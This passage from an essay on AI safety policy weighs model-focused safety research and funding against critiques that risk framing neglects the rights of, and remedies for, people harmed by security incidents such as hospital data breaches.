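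Studies like that take longer and need cooperation from people who may not want to give it. A laboratory can run the same hacking test on eight models in a few days and publish a chart. To learn how a hospital handled a break-in, researchers need its logs and honest interviews with staff who may fear for their jobs. This gives the field a reason to drift towards questions about models, even if nobody thinks they matter more. For example, Domino and Weedon observe that the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in excluded governance from its scope, although human decisions had contributed to the break-in.

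The UK's AI Security Institute has funded both kinds of work. In 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, it announced £8.5 million for research on "systemic" safety, which covers how society can withstand AI's effects. In 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research. Two programmes at one institute are weak evidence of how the field as a whole divides its money.

Companies are putting more people into safety, mainly on the model side. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that dozens of Anthropic's engineers and researchers have switched from making models more capable to working on alignment, security and safeguards. More than 100 others are following, including several who led the capability work. Anthropic also says it has repaired over 18,000 security flaws in its own systems. Those repairs make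 it harder to steal a model, which matters to both camps, but they don't fix flaws in other organizations' systems, such as those of hospitals.

Anthropic's own policy proposals are broader than this. According to The Decoder, the framework it published in June combines duties for developers with investment in society's ability to withstand threats, including biological ones. Narayanan and Kapoor would welcome the investment but might object to tying it to AI. They say governments have long spent far too little on preventing pandemics, and they would be glad if fear of AI made the work more urgent. But they think it would be a mistake to treat pandemics as an AI problem and spend the money on AI-specific measures, since restrictions on dangerous materials work whether or not a terrorist uses AI.

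### Rights and remedies

Domino and Weedon make the more basic objection that experts treat AI risk as an objective property of a model, although somebody has chosen which harms to name, measure and deal with first. Companies write many of the risk classifications themselves, in a vocabulary of "mitigations" and "safeguards" that directs attention to technical fixes and the company's own exposure. Questions about rights, accountability and remedy then seem secondary. They say that both the June directive and the Hugging Face break-in led to more discussion of models and thresholds than of the people affected.

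The two plans for the hospital cover the model, the gateway, the managers and the police, but neither of them, not even the one based on human failure, provides for a patient whose records a criminal has stolen. She may need to know what was in the records, and she may need money, help with identity theft, or somebody outside the hospital to complain to.

This critique predates the events of 2026. In 2023 the British government was hiring technical experts to prepare for the dangers of frontier AI. Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger replied in the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety* that technical expertise alone had never made a dangerous technology safe. Engineers designed seat belts and crash-test dummies around the average man, and women died in cars at much higher rates. Pulse oximeters were less accurate on darker skin, so during the COVID pandemic hospitals missed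 dangerously low blood oxygen levels in some of the worst-affected groups. Vallor and Luger want officials who call a system "low-risk" to say which people it is low-risk for.

Their examples are good evidence that a narrow group of experts can overlook whole groups of people. They aren't evidence against testing models, since better testing on women and on patients with darker skin would have revealed both problems. The technical framing also has one strong reply, which is that remedies come after the harm, and nobody can compensate people killed by an engineered epidemic. Preventing such harms protects people's rights better than any court could.

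Most harms aren't of that kind, and for them the critique has practical consequences. A legislature could require a company that reports an incident to list who was affected and what it has done for them, and could give those people a right to see the report. The EU AI Act already takes a step in this direction. It will require public bodies to assess how certain high-risk systems might affect people's fundamental rights before using them, though that duty is among those postponed to December 2027.
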